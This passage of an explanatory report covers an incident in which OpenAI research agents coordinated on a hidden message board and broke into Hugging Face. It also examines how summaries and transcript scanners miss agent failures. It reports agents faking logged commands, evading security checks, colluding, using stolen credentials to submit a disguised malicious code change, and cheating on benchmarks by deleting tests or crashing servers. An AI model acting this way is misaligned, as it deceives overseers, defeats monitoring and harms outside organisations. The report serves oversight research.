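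The OpenAI case doesn't fit this pattern well. Responders investigated the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, and each time they found real activity by agents. Fatigue could still have influenced the June decision if the same staff had cleared hundreds of harmless alerts from similar tests, but there is no public evidence of that.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the gradual process in which people in an organisation come to accept departures from its own standards as normal because nothing terrible has happened so far. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had found damage to the booster rockets' seals after earlier flights. The design did not allow for such damage, but each time they analysed it and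 judged the risk acceptable. The next case then looked like something they already understood. In Vaughan's account, the people involved mostly followed the rules and believed their own analysis.

Parts of Vaughan's account fit OpenAI. Agents crossed boundaries for weeks without visible harm, and the run of 27 June continued after responders had found the crossing. Restarting evaluations on 7 July resembles clearing the shuttle to fly after a repair. But Vaughan described a group that saw the same anomaly repeatedly and came to see it as normal. At OpenAI, different people saw different anomalies, and the July leaders didn't know about the message board, so they could hardly have grown used to it. Her concept would explain the June decision if the on-call staff had already seen and accepted similar behaviour. Poor communication is the simpler explanation for the July decision.

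### Inconvenient without a lie

A failure can go unaddressed even if everyone reports honestly. Suppose an alert has probability p of being serious, a serious incident would do damage L, and stopping the run costs C. Stopping is worthwhile when

p × L > C.

If stopping a run causes a loss of 1 unit and an incident causes a loss of 1,000, anyone who counts all the damage should stop once the probability of an incident exceeds 0.1%. Suppose the person on call is held responsible for the whole delay but only a fiftieth of the damage, because most of it would fall on another company. For that person, stopping is worthwhile only when the probability exceeds 5%. If the risk is 2%, they can let the run continue and truthfully write that the alert was probably harmless.

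Narrow responsibilities have a similar effect. A team whose job is to restore a service may truthfully close its ticket once the service works, even if the failure remains unaddressed. Public accounts can also be accurate while omitting embarrassing facts. Eastland's *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* covers a 5 August conference talk by two OpenAI employees and describes the message boards as undetected. That may well be true of the first message, on 12 May, but three weeks after the talk OpenAI disclosed that a team had seen the board in late May.

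Disclosure to outsiders adds another delay. An AI agent gained access to a Medicare portal, a website of the US public health insurance programme, in June 2026. Its developer discovered this in August and notified the government in September. Better detection could have shortened the wait before August, but not the wait from August to September, when the developer already knew. The developer may have spent part of that time establishing what the agent had reached, which is a legitimate reason to wait, but we can't tell from the dates alone whether it did so or was reluctant to disclose. Either way, the government could not use the information to protect the portal during that time. OpenAI, by contrast, told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and was investigating it, so staying silent would have been riskier.

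The law put little pressure on OpenAI to disclose. Fortune (2026) notes that the public knows about the attack only because both companies chose to disclose it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that this duty begins when a model goes on the market, and the internal research model never did.

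### Escalation rules fixed in advance

An escalation rule specifies in advance which events people must report, to whom, and when work has to stop. Its main advantage is that the people on call no longer have to weigh a release date against an uncertain danger. It can also let them act before they fully understand what is happening, which removes one factor from the product at the start of this section.

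OpenAI now reverses the burden of proof for most-severe alerts by expecting responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The responders on 27 June had shown that the alert was real, so the new rule would have required a pause if the alert counted as most severe. OpenAI is still developing its severity levels, but the planned triggers include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, and the June responders had evidence of both. The planned protocol also covers behaviour that employees notice themselves, as the team did in May.

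OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor surfacing a problem. If it had met that goal on 19 July and staff had then taken the 30 minutes for a decision, a pause would have come by about 13:03 UTC, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets.

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors of written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible but generous, because the company improved the monitors' recall for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An earlier page might not have prevented the break-in either, since the flag of 27 June came two weeks before it and did not.

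Strict rules can also cause alarm fatigue. If monitors covered 100,000 runs a day and wrongly paged someone about one in a thousand, a page would arrive about every 14 minutes, with half an hour to clear each one. Under that load, staff would be tempted to declare alerts false too readily, or managers to lower their severity level. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown. That would remove the temptation to dismiss alerts but strengthen the temptation to downgrade them, since every false alarm would then stop an experiment. Recording each downgrade and the reason for it would at least let a later reviewer see whether the alarms had become more accurate or the staff more tolerant.

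## What summaries leave out

A responder who has 30 minutes to clear an alert cannot read a million-token transcript, and a manager or regulator who wants to know what a thousand agents did last week cannot read all of their transcripts. They need summaries, which a language model can write in minutes. But every summary leaves things out, and someone who has read only the summary cannot tell whether it omitted a failure.

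### Summaries of summaries

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. One way to summarise a longer record is to split it into pieces, have the model summarise each piece, and then have it summarise the summaries. This is called hierarchical summarisation, and it can have as many levels as the record requires.

Suppose a developer wants a model to report on 1,300 runs of four million tokens each, and the model's context window holds 200,000 tokens. The model splits each transcript into 20 pieces and summarizes each piece in 1,000 tokens. It then condenses the 20 summaries of each run into a paragraph of 150 tokens. The 1,300 paragraphs come to 195,000 tokens, which just fits into one context window, and from these the model writes a report of 2,000 tokens. The report is 2.6 million times shorter than the transcripts. An equal split would give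 each run about one word.

### Four ways to lose a failure

In the hypothetical run at the start of this report, an agent deleted a failing test and then reported that the refund calculator worked. A summary could leave out this failure in four ways.

The simplest problem with summaries is omission. "The agent changed a rounding rule and ran the tests three times" is true, but it leaves out the deletion, which was a single short command.

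The summary could also mention the deletion in milder words, such as "The agent tidied up the test files," which few readers would look into.

A summary of many runs can hide how serious a failure was. If 999 of 1,000 agents repaired their software and one wiped a customer database, "agents succeeded in 99.9% of runs" is correct, but the success rate would be the same if the one failure had been a misspelt file name.

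Finally, the summary could repeat the agent's own account: "The agent fixed the calculator, and all tests pass." Much of a transcript is the agent's reasoning and explanations, so it already contains a description of what happened that is easy to copy. Model judges that rely on a confident closing message make the same mistake.

Each kind of loss needs a different precaution. Quoting the command an agent ran makes it harder to understate what the agent did, and listing the worst runs separately keeps an average from hiding them. A summariser can also report what the tools returned separately from what the agent claimed. Omission is the hardest to guard against, because someone has to go back to the transcript to notice it.

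### The chance that a detail survives

If each of three levels keeps a detail with probability 0.9, the detail reaches the final report with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73.

Together, the three levels lose more than a quarter of such details, although each seems reliable on its own. Each level would have to keep about 97% of them for 90% to remain after all three.

This calculation assumes that the levels are independent, meaning that surviving one level does not change a detail's chance of surviving the next. That is often false when the same model is used at every level, because it selects details by the same criteria each time. In the extreme case, it always keeps the same nine details in ten and drops the tenth as routine. Then 90% of details reach the report instead of 73%, but running the process again does not recover the rest. Two separate reports would both miss the same 10%,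 whereas with independent losses they would both miss a given detail only about 7% of the time.

When one level of summary softens the description of a failure, the next level is more likely to leave it out. Suppose there are three levels, and each keeps 90% of plainly described failures but only half of those described mildly. If the first level softens the failures it keeps, a plainly described failure has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5, or less than a quarter, of reaching the report.

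A detail is also more likely to reach the report if it occurs repeatedly. If it appears in three pieces and each mention has an independent 73% chance of getting through, at least one will get through 98% of the time. A single command that wipes a database would have only a 73% chance.

Some failures can't be seen in any single piece. An agent might switch off a safety check in the third piece, promise to switch it back on, and never do so. The summary of that piece may record a sensible temporary measure, and the other summaries have nothing to record about the check. Whoever combines them would have to notice that no summary mentions the check being switched back on.

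### Experiments on scientific texts

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested how models change the scope of a claim. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a quantity ("parental warmth is protective"), put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. A summary was overgeneralised if it had a broad conclusion and the original did not.

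Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. Many more of the summaries did:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that stressed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy usually made broad conclusions more likely, nearly doubling their odds across the abstracts, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.7 to zero reduced the odds by 76%. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles.

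This is strong evidence that fluent summaries can drop the limits of a finding, but it does not show how often readers form a false belief as a result. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were true, and they counted a change of tense the same as a new medical recommendation. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* adds that the texts were largely medical and that experts wrote the human summaries. Its headline is only partly right about newer models, since ChatGPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo but the later ChatGPT-4.5 did better than both, with 41 broad conclusions. All these models are now out of date.

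A broad statement also misleads some readers more than others. In a follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". They warn that such claims can lead to overgeneralisation when audiences understand them differently. A summary of an agent's work carries a similar risk. "The code passed the 12 tests the agent ran" easily becomes "the code works", which an engineer and a manager may understand differently.

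Models can also write summaries that are too vague. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites research by Tang and colleagues, who found that models' summaries of medical evidence sometimes overstated results and sometimes misrepresented them by introducing ambiguity.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reviews studies in which people preferred model-written summaries to human ones, model judges rated them higher, and they contained fewer invented statements. The paper disputes the conclusion that models have largely solved summarisation. Model judges can favour text like their own, and counts of invented statements can penalise human writers for deliberately adding useful context. A more basic objection to using summaries to check agents is that a summary can be pleasant to read and contain no false statements, yet omit the one failure that mattered.

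These experiments used scientific and medical texts, not agent transcripts. The abstracts and articles were also far shorter than a transcript of several million tokens, so the results do not show how losses build up when summaries are themselves summarized.

### Agents that learn from summaries

Agents also read summaries of their own past runs. Some agents improve without changing the model's parameters, by storing experience from earlier tasks and consulting it in later ones. They may store raw experience, meaning records of whole successful runs, or condensed experience, meaning short lessons a model has drawn from successes and failures.

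Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents use what is in the store by altering the stored text and checking whether the agent's behaviour changed. If it didn't, the agent had probably not been relying on that text. They tested four such systems on nine benchmarks, including web navigation, online shopping and chores in a simulated household.

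When the researchers blanked out the raw records or replaced them with records of unrelated tasks, performance dropped sharply on most tasks. Similar changes to the condensed lessons usually made little difference. In one example, they replaced advice on handling ambiguous search results with the remark that "literature contains various genres and styles", and in another with strings of symbols.

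The agents may have ignored the lessons because they also had the raw records. To check this, Zhao and colleagues tested a system that stores only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered its success on all four kinds of web task, but replacing them with irrelevant or meaningless text made almost no difference and sometimes helped slightly. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from having a block of advice, whatever it contained. Larger models performed better overall but were no more sensitive to the content of the lessons.

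Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to the lessons, many of which were too vague to guide an action. Measurements inside one model also showed that the lessons influenced its output much less than the current task did. Sometimes the agent did not need help. On two sets of 100 factual questions, altering either kind of experience changed the score by at most five points.

Lessons could also do harm. The researchers examined tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. In half of these failures on map tasks, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash jumped to a conclusion because a lesson suggested what it should find. Agents that did this often skipped a check or stopped early.

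The "corrupted" lessons were a weak test because they contained some error markers but left most of the advice legible, so an agent could still have followed it. The irrelevant lessons and the symbols do not have this problem, and they gave similar results. The study measured whether agents use summaries, not what the summaries omit, but the two may be connected. If a lesson has already lost the specific facts that made the original run useful, replacing it with nonsense does little to hurt the agent's performance.

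If an agent's behaviour depends mostly on the raw records of its past runs, deleting a bad lesson may change nothing. A stored run in which a shortcut succeeded could influence the agent more than a written warning against that shortcut. A reviewer may still treat the stored lessons as a record of what the agent has learned, because they are short and easy to read.

### METR's analysis of the Hugging Face break-in

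METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face is a detailed example of people relying on machine-written summaries of agents' work. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files, and when reassembled they amounted to more than 70,000 messages and files.

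In six days, three people could have read perhaps one or two of the longer transcripts, so the investigators used agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the analysis. These agents often directed sub-agents, which could have sub-agents of their own. By the last visit, the agents could process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each would take a little over three minutes. The investigation used about $400,000 in API credits for model access, or roughly $300 per transcript.

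#### How the analysis worked

The investigators chose 12 kinds of behaviour to look for, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving humans and tampering with transcripts. For each, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every context window in the transcripts and listed the most relevant entries. It explained what was happening in each entry and rated its importance from 1 to 5.

An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others. It searched some of their source transcripts, sometimes had a sub-agent read one in full, and wrote up how common and how serious the behaviour was. The investigators based their report on these write-ups and on messages and transcript excerpts that they read themselves.

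This is a form of hierarchical summarisation, but it is better than asking for shorter and shorter summaries because each search had a specific question and the lists pointed to entries that a person could look up. The random selection also gave lower-rated entries a chance of being read, though it could not recover anything the first pass had failed to list.

To sort the messages by project, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the five most important messages that an agent wrote in each context window and the ten most important that it read. If an agent wrote six important messages in one window, one was left out, while trivial messages could be included from a quiet window. The investigators believe that the selected messages were reasonably representative overall. That may well be true for the large projects, which produced thousands of messages, but a project that came up only rarely could more easily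 have been missed.

An analysis agent then devised 56 categories of work, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned the messages to them. Terra was very unreliable at distinguishing attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so the investigators merged those two categories. They did this sorting at the last minute and had no chance to check how much context Terra had received for each message.

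The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, one person would need more than 33 hours to read them, and the investigators found that the pages were hard to understand and often omitted the most important findings. Some omissions also occurred at the final stage, when humans read the analysis, because the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the material on joint projects, team structures or, on their last visit, how agents evaded security checks.

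#### Errors in the analysis

One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when it prepared a draft figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported several non-existent differences between two sets of transcripts. When the investigators asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting, many of its claims did not hold up, although it found some real conflicts between agents.

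The search for transcript tampering also missed cases. Some agents had found a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran. An earlier search for deception did not detect this, and the investigators added a dedicated search after finding examples in follow-up work. It found such fakes in 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, but missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. The investigators think this was mostly because the fakes were complex and relied on background processes that were hard for GPT-5.6 Sol to follow. An agent could start such a process at one point and produce the false output later, so the evidence could be far apart in the transcript.

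The 96 is therefore a minimum, and the known misses do not reveal how far it falls short.

The wording of a question could also change a result a lot. One classifier flagged at least 20% of agents as clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of tampering with the scorer. A summary that gives only one of these figures doesn't show that the result depends on what was counted.

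In the clearest example of an analysis agent adopting another agent's account, the other agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look like a harmless diagnostic test. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive, and the investigators judged its account substantially misleading.

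They then asked another analysis agent to review the episode. It suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because the agent under review had received approval from the message board, which consisted of other agents taking part in the same attack. It added that, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved too. The second review, from the same model, was thus further from the truth than the first, as one would expect if both reviewers tended to see events from the agent's point of view.

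A charitable reading can be right. In another case, an agent reasoned that a different way of loading code would be "less suspicious". An analysis agent argued that this meant less suspicious to software that rejected malicious-looking web addresses, not to a person. The context may support that, but the investigators could not read deeply enough to check every such judgement. They also worried that the summaries were biased in the other direction, exaggerating how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

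Checking by hand had limited value. The investigators read some random excerpts, but analysis agents had selected most of the transcript passages they read. Reading the selected passages could catch a false claim about them but was unlikely to reveal passages that the agents had overlooked. The passages were also hard to interpret without a lot of context. For most of the investigation, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage of a project, and they learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name.

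#### How far to trust the findings

The investigators concluded that their analysis agents were often unreliable and had considerably worse judgement than human researchers. They believe a reasonable person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors and written more useful reports. Better prompts helped somewhat. But the investigators concluded that, without AI, an investigation like theirs would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available.

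Both judgements seem right. The comparison assumes a human researcher with enough time, which for this many transcripts would have meant decades. Realistically, three people could have read only a tiny fraction of the records. They might have produced a very good account of a few agents, but they could not have shown that about 700 agents joined the attack.

Errors like these matter most for findings that something never or hardly ever happened, because those findings depend on how much the searches missed. The search for agents that considered warning a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real, and none of those agents went on to raise the alarm. The false hits were easy to discard, but nobody knows how many real cases the search overlooked. Findings that something did happen are more secure. They can be checked by opening the relevant transcript, and the mass attack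 would still be a mass attack if the count of 700 were off by a hundred.

Deliberate deception is a harder problem. GPT-5.6 Sol was not a neutral analyst, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were based on the same model. The investigators noticed no specific case of it lying in its analysis, but they could not rule this out and were not confident that they would have detected it. Reading about agents that colluded might have made the analysis agents more inclined to collude. The misleading account of the code change does not show whether the model lied, because an honest analyst could have written the same thing after taking the agent's explanation at face value. Repeating some of the searches with another developer's model would be a useful test, though both models could miss the same things.

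This uncertainty matters most for the finding that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That finding rests largely on a search by GPT-5.6 Sol and on an analysis agent's summary of the results. According to the full report, the search could have missed much stronger examples, especially if there were only a few. OpenAI's researchers told the investigators that OpenAI's own monitoring for severe deception had found nothing notable, but that work was unfinished.

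People drop such warnings from summaries too. A thread summarising the report, which METR's partner Redwood Research republished on 27 August, repeats that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". It mentions that the finding came from a search, but not that AI agents did most of the analysis or that the search could have missed stronger cases. The thread does link to the full report, which includes both caveats.

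## How transcript-checking tools work and what they miss

METR's investigators had to devise their searches in a few days. Organisations that regularly test agents use transcript-checking software, such as Inspect Scout and Docent, which applies the same check to thousands of transcripts and records which ones it flags. How much to trust a flag, or the absence of one, depends on the evidence the check uses and on whether anyone has measured its errors.

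### Four kinds of check

Direct tests of the final state give the strongest evidence. In the invented run in which an agent deleted a failing test, running a protected copy of all 42 tests would show that the refund calculator still returns 100 instead of 90, whatever the agent wrote. Such a test shows whether a particular condition holds at the end of a run, but not how the agent brought it about. The CVE-Bench benchmark asks agents to exploit known security flaws, and its grader checks whether an attack had a particular effect on a server, such as making it unresponsive. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GPT-4o had passed one task by sending the server random data until it stopped responding, without using the flaw. In other CVE-Bench tasks, agents had to make a web application contact a particular server, and some agents contacted it themselves.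 *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that success rates fell by up to 10% after the developers blocked this shortcut, which affected three tasks.

A fixed rule searches the transcript for a pattern. For example, one of Scout's example scanners searches tool output for "command not found" and records which program was missing. A rule like this gives the same result every time and takes almost no compute. It can detect certain words or commands but not what they mean, and it misses anything phrased differently. Rules therefore work best on standardized text from software, such as error messages.

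A language-model scanner reads all or part of a transcript and applies written criteria. It can recognise a refusal in any wording or judge whether a shortcut was legitimate, but its verdicts are unverified until someone has compared a sample of them with careful human judgements. Dubois and colleagues list some typical errors. The model may continue the agent's task instead of grading it, refuse to assess the transcript, or claim that it contains something it does not. Making the model cite the relevant messages reduces these false claims and shows a human reviewer where to look. Dubois and colleagues also recommend validating the scanner again whenever its underlying model changes.

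In an open-ended search, a person or model looks for anything odd, without fixed criteria. This can reveal kinds of failure nobody had thought of. But a search that finds nothing is very weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because nobody can say what it covered. METR's investigators also found that someone has to verify each claim such a search produces. One compromise is to give a scanner an "other" category for problems that its criteria leave out.

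Checks that can find a wider range of failures tend to provide weaker evidence. It often makes sense to start with open-ended reading, write criteria for any failures found, and then turn those criteria into a rule or a direct test where possible.

### Building a scanner in Inspect Scout

Meridian Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly built the open-source program Inspect Scout. The Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model knows it is being tested, and attempts to use unavailable tools. Dubois and colleagues show how to build the refusal scanner in seven steps.

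1. They began with a broad question, whether they could trust the results of a cybersecurity evaluation. Agents had attempted the 40 capture-the-flag challenges of a benchmark called Cybench ten times each, using up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and had scored unexpectedly low.
2. They collected transcripts from this and similar evaluations in a database and removed empty and incomplete runs. This left 1,247 transcripts from four models.
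3. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found agents that called a step too dangerous or stopped halfway. A keyword search confirmed a few refusals but missed others.
4. They narrowed the question to whether refusals had caused the failures, and listed the signs to look for, including indirect ones such as drifting into a side activity.
5. They wrote instructions for a language-model scanner with four categories. An agent could make an earnest attempt, object but still make progress, avoid the task without openly refusing, or refuse throughout. The scanner read whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In trials on 10 and then 20 transcripts, it sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so they clarified the instructions.
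6. A researcher labelled a validation set by hand, and Scout compared these labels with the scanner's output.
7. They counted the refusals of each model. An evaluator could now rerun the affected attempts or test whether some tasks provoke more refusals than others.

The scanner agreed with the human labels almost perfectly. On 400 samples, its F1 score for whether a refusal had occurred was 0.998, and it chose the right category 99% of the time, which means about four errors. (The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next, so it is unclear which model achieved this.)

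Reviewing these results still led Dubois and colleagues to change the scanner. Some agents had given up early, claiming that the challenge was unsolvable or that their environment was faulty, so the researchers extended the definition of an indirect refusal to cover such cases and ran the scanner again. The near-perfect score had therefore measured agreement with a definition they later found too narrow. A strict test of the revised scanner would need new transcripts, because the old ones had shaped the revision. But the new definition also counts an agent as refusing when it correctly reports that a challenge is broken.

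Refusals are also easier to scan for than most behaviours. Dubois and colleagues consider them objective enough for one researcher to label, whereas judgements about harmfulness or tone require several people, who will often disagree. They list as open questions how transcript length affects a scanner's reliability and how much its output varies from one run to the next.

Docent, a tool from Transluce, uses language models to find transcripts that match a written description of a behaviour, called a rubric. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) chose it for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* because new rubrics were easy to write and it could handle logs from many benchmarks. They assessed its accuracy by hand, examining a sample of the logs it had flagged. Scout requires some programming, but it can run fixed rules as well as language-model scanners, and it automatically compares their output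 with human labels.

### What the tools found

#### Refusals in 6,390 transcripts

In a 2025 study, the UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. The study did not name the models or their two developers. One model, labelled B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts, which pass rates alone would not have shown.

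Transcript lengths revealed that the model B4 was repeatedly refusing to answer. About 30% of its transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in these were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered this text into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The tool marked each refusal as a wrong answer, and the run continued. A keyword search found usage-policy warnings in 31% of the transcripts of another model, B5.

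Some models gradually stopped working without refusing outright. To find these cases, the UK AI Security Institute had GPT-4.1 check individual messages for statements such as "The task can't be solved with the information provided". In a sample of unsolved tasks, three models made such statements, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20 to 60% of their messages. Checking single messages was more reliable than checking whole transcripts. But Scout's refusal scanner had to read whole transcripts to tell whether an agent complied later, so the best amount of text to give a scanner depends on the question.

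Checking 90 long transcripts for one statement cost about £30. At that price, checking all 6,390 would have cost about £2,100 per statement, far less than paying people to read them. But the UK AI Security Institute only spot-checked the scanner's results and did not measure its error rates. The finding about B4 is more reliable than the percentages for gradual disengagement, because anyone with the transcripts can search for B4's exact words.

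#### Cheating in CAISI's evaluations

Hamin and Edelman (2025), in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it was built, so that the measurement is no longer valid. Hamin and Edelman work at CAISI, which searched its past transcripts for such cases and reported these results:

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Share of transcripts |
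|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or writing code only for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashing the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

The table counts only runs in which cheating led to a pass. The two rows for SWE-bench Verified represent seven cases in about 2,500 attempts by five models. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All the models tested on Cybench tried to guess the secret string in at least one task, and none succeeded. A developer who wants to know what an agent is inclined to try would learn more from these failed attempts than from the table. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, which included o3 and GPT-5, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents.

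CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a search for cheating in transcripts. Three language models read each transcript along with a rubric of known forms of cheating, the original score and information about the intended solution. Each model reported any cheating it found with a confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a case if the average confidence was at least 5. People then confirmed every successful case, but the figures are lower bounds because the search may have missed others.

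Averaging makes such misses more likely. If a model that reports nothing counts as zero, one model with a confidence of 10 and two that report nothing average only 3.3, so the case is missed. Averaging filters out one model's false alarms, but also any case that only one model could recognise. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that, while developing the rubric, the team preferred "overzealous" reviewers that flagged, for instance, any internet search. People could discard the false alarms, but they would have learned nothing from a missed case.

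#### A leak in an official agent

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 running 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. Their log analysis revealed a bug in one of the agents for tau-bench, the customer service benchmark, only after they had finished evaluating it. The agent came with the benchmark's official code, and some of the worked examples in its prompt were actual tasks from the benchmark, so it had seen part of the test in advance. Kapoor and colleagues excluded its results. They could not have detected the leak from the score, because a leak just makes an agent look more capable.

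Docent also found environmental barriers (browser crashes or missing files and software) in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three other benchmarks. These percentages are less certain than the leak, which a person can confirm by comparing the prompt with the benchmark.

#### Flaws in benchmarks

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, July 2026) tested scanners for four kinds of flaw: agents have access to the answer, agents can guess the answer, agents' tools are broken, or the task doesn't specify the format of the answer. Five human reviewers rated transcripts from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a flaw that affects whether agents pass).

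The scanners uncovered confirmed problems in five widely used benchmarks, including some that would have been difficult or impossible for the human reviewers to identify without help. The scanners also missed cases, and their performance varied substantially between benchmarks, kinds of flaw and models. A scanner that works well on one benchmark therefore needs to be validated again before anyone relies on it for another.

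Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts someone must check to rule out a flaw that affects 5% or more of them. By the rule of three, a check that recognised every flaw would have to cover about 60 transcripts and find nothing, and a check with recall r would have to cover about 60/r. They assumed a recall of 80% for humans and 50% for scanners, which gives 75 and 120 transcripts. These totals are too low if the true recall is lower than assumed. A scanner with a recall of 10%, for example, would have to check about 600 transcripts.

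### Why recall is hard to measure

Suppose a scanner checks 10,000 runs for a certain failure and flags 200. Reviewers read all 200 and confirm 150, so its precision is 75%. Its recall is

150 / (150 + M),

where M is the number of failures among the 9,800 unflagged runs. If M is 0, recall is 100%. If M is 1,350, recall is 10%. Reading the flags again cannot distinguish these cases. This is why the manual checks by Kapoor and colleagues measured only precision, and why Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to review runs without flags too.

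#### Auditing a random sample of unflagged runs

The simplest remedy is to read a random sample of the unflagged runs. Suppose a reviewer reads 500 and finds five failures, or 1%. This suggests that the tool missed about 98 failures among all 9,800 unflagged runs. Its recall would then be 150 out of 248, or about 60%.

Five failures are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged runs that failed is about 0.33% to 2.3%, which corresponds to 32 to 227 missed failures and a recall of 40% to 82%. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%, the reviewer would have to read about 3,060 unflagged runs, nearly a third of the total, and find no failures.

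An audit's estimate also depends on how many failures the reviewer notices. If the reviewer notices only four in five, the estimate of 98 should be about 123. A related problem arises in the tests by Mohl and colleagues, where human reviewers could see the scanners' output when they labelled the test set, but not when they labelled the development set. The output helped them confirm obscure flaws, but reviewers may look less carefully when they see that a scanner found nothing. Any flaw that both missed would then count as a correct result and make the scanner's recall look better than it was.

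Audits are almost useless for finding very rare failures. If a scanner had found five of the six affected runs in Anthropic's July review, a reviewer who read 10,000 of the unflagged runs would have had a 7% chance of finding the sixth.

#### Planting known failures

An evaluator can also add runs known to contain the failure and count how many the scanner flags. If it flags 80 of 100 planted failures, its recall on them is 80%, with a confidence interval from about 71 to 87%. This takes far less reading than an audit and works no matter how rare the real failures are. The evaluator only has to remove the planted runs before reporting results.

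However, the planted failures may be easier to find than the real ones. If the scanner found 80% of all failures, the 150 confirmed ones would imply a total of about 188, but the audit's estimate was 248. Both the 80% recall on planted failures and the audit's estimate could be accurate. Suppose that 150 of the 248 real failures resemble the planted ones, and that the scanner found 80% of these, or 120. It would then have found only 30 of the other 98. Planted failures cannot be used to measure how well a scanner detects kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant.

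Mohl and colleagues found few clear violations in their natural transcripts, so they altered tasks and prompts to create more. They used these planted flaws to help develop the scanners but kept them out of the final test. The reported performance therefore covers only naturally occurring flaws, which makes it more relevant to real benchmarks but leaves fewer cases from which to estimate recall.

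Failures that investigators find by other means can show what a search misses, just as planted ones can. METR's investigators already knew of some faked commands, which is the only reason they learned that their search for them had missed cases. Such failures are real, but they are not a random sample either, because they are ones that someone was able to find.

#### Comparing two independent checkers

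Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method can estimate the number of failures. Suppose scanner A finds 150 confirmed failures, scanner B finds 120 in the same runs, and 90 are on both lists.

| | Found by B | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 90 | 60 |
| Missed by A | 30 | unknown |

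B found 90 of A's 150 failures, or 60%. If the scanners are independent, B should also have found 60% of all failures. Its 120 failures then imply a total of 200. In general, if A finds n₁ failures, B finds n₂ and both find m, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate of the total is

N̂ = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Here N̂ = 150 × 120 / 90 = 200. Together the two scanners found 180 different failures, so they missed about 20, and A's recall is 75%. Nobody had to read the unflagged runs, but someone had to confirm the flags, because false alarms would distort all three numbers.

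#### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

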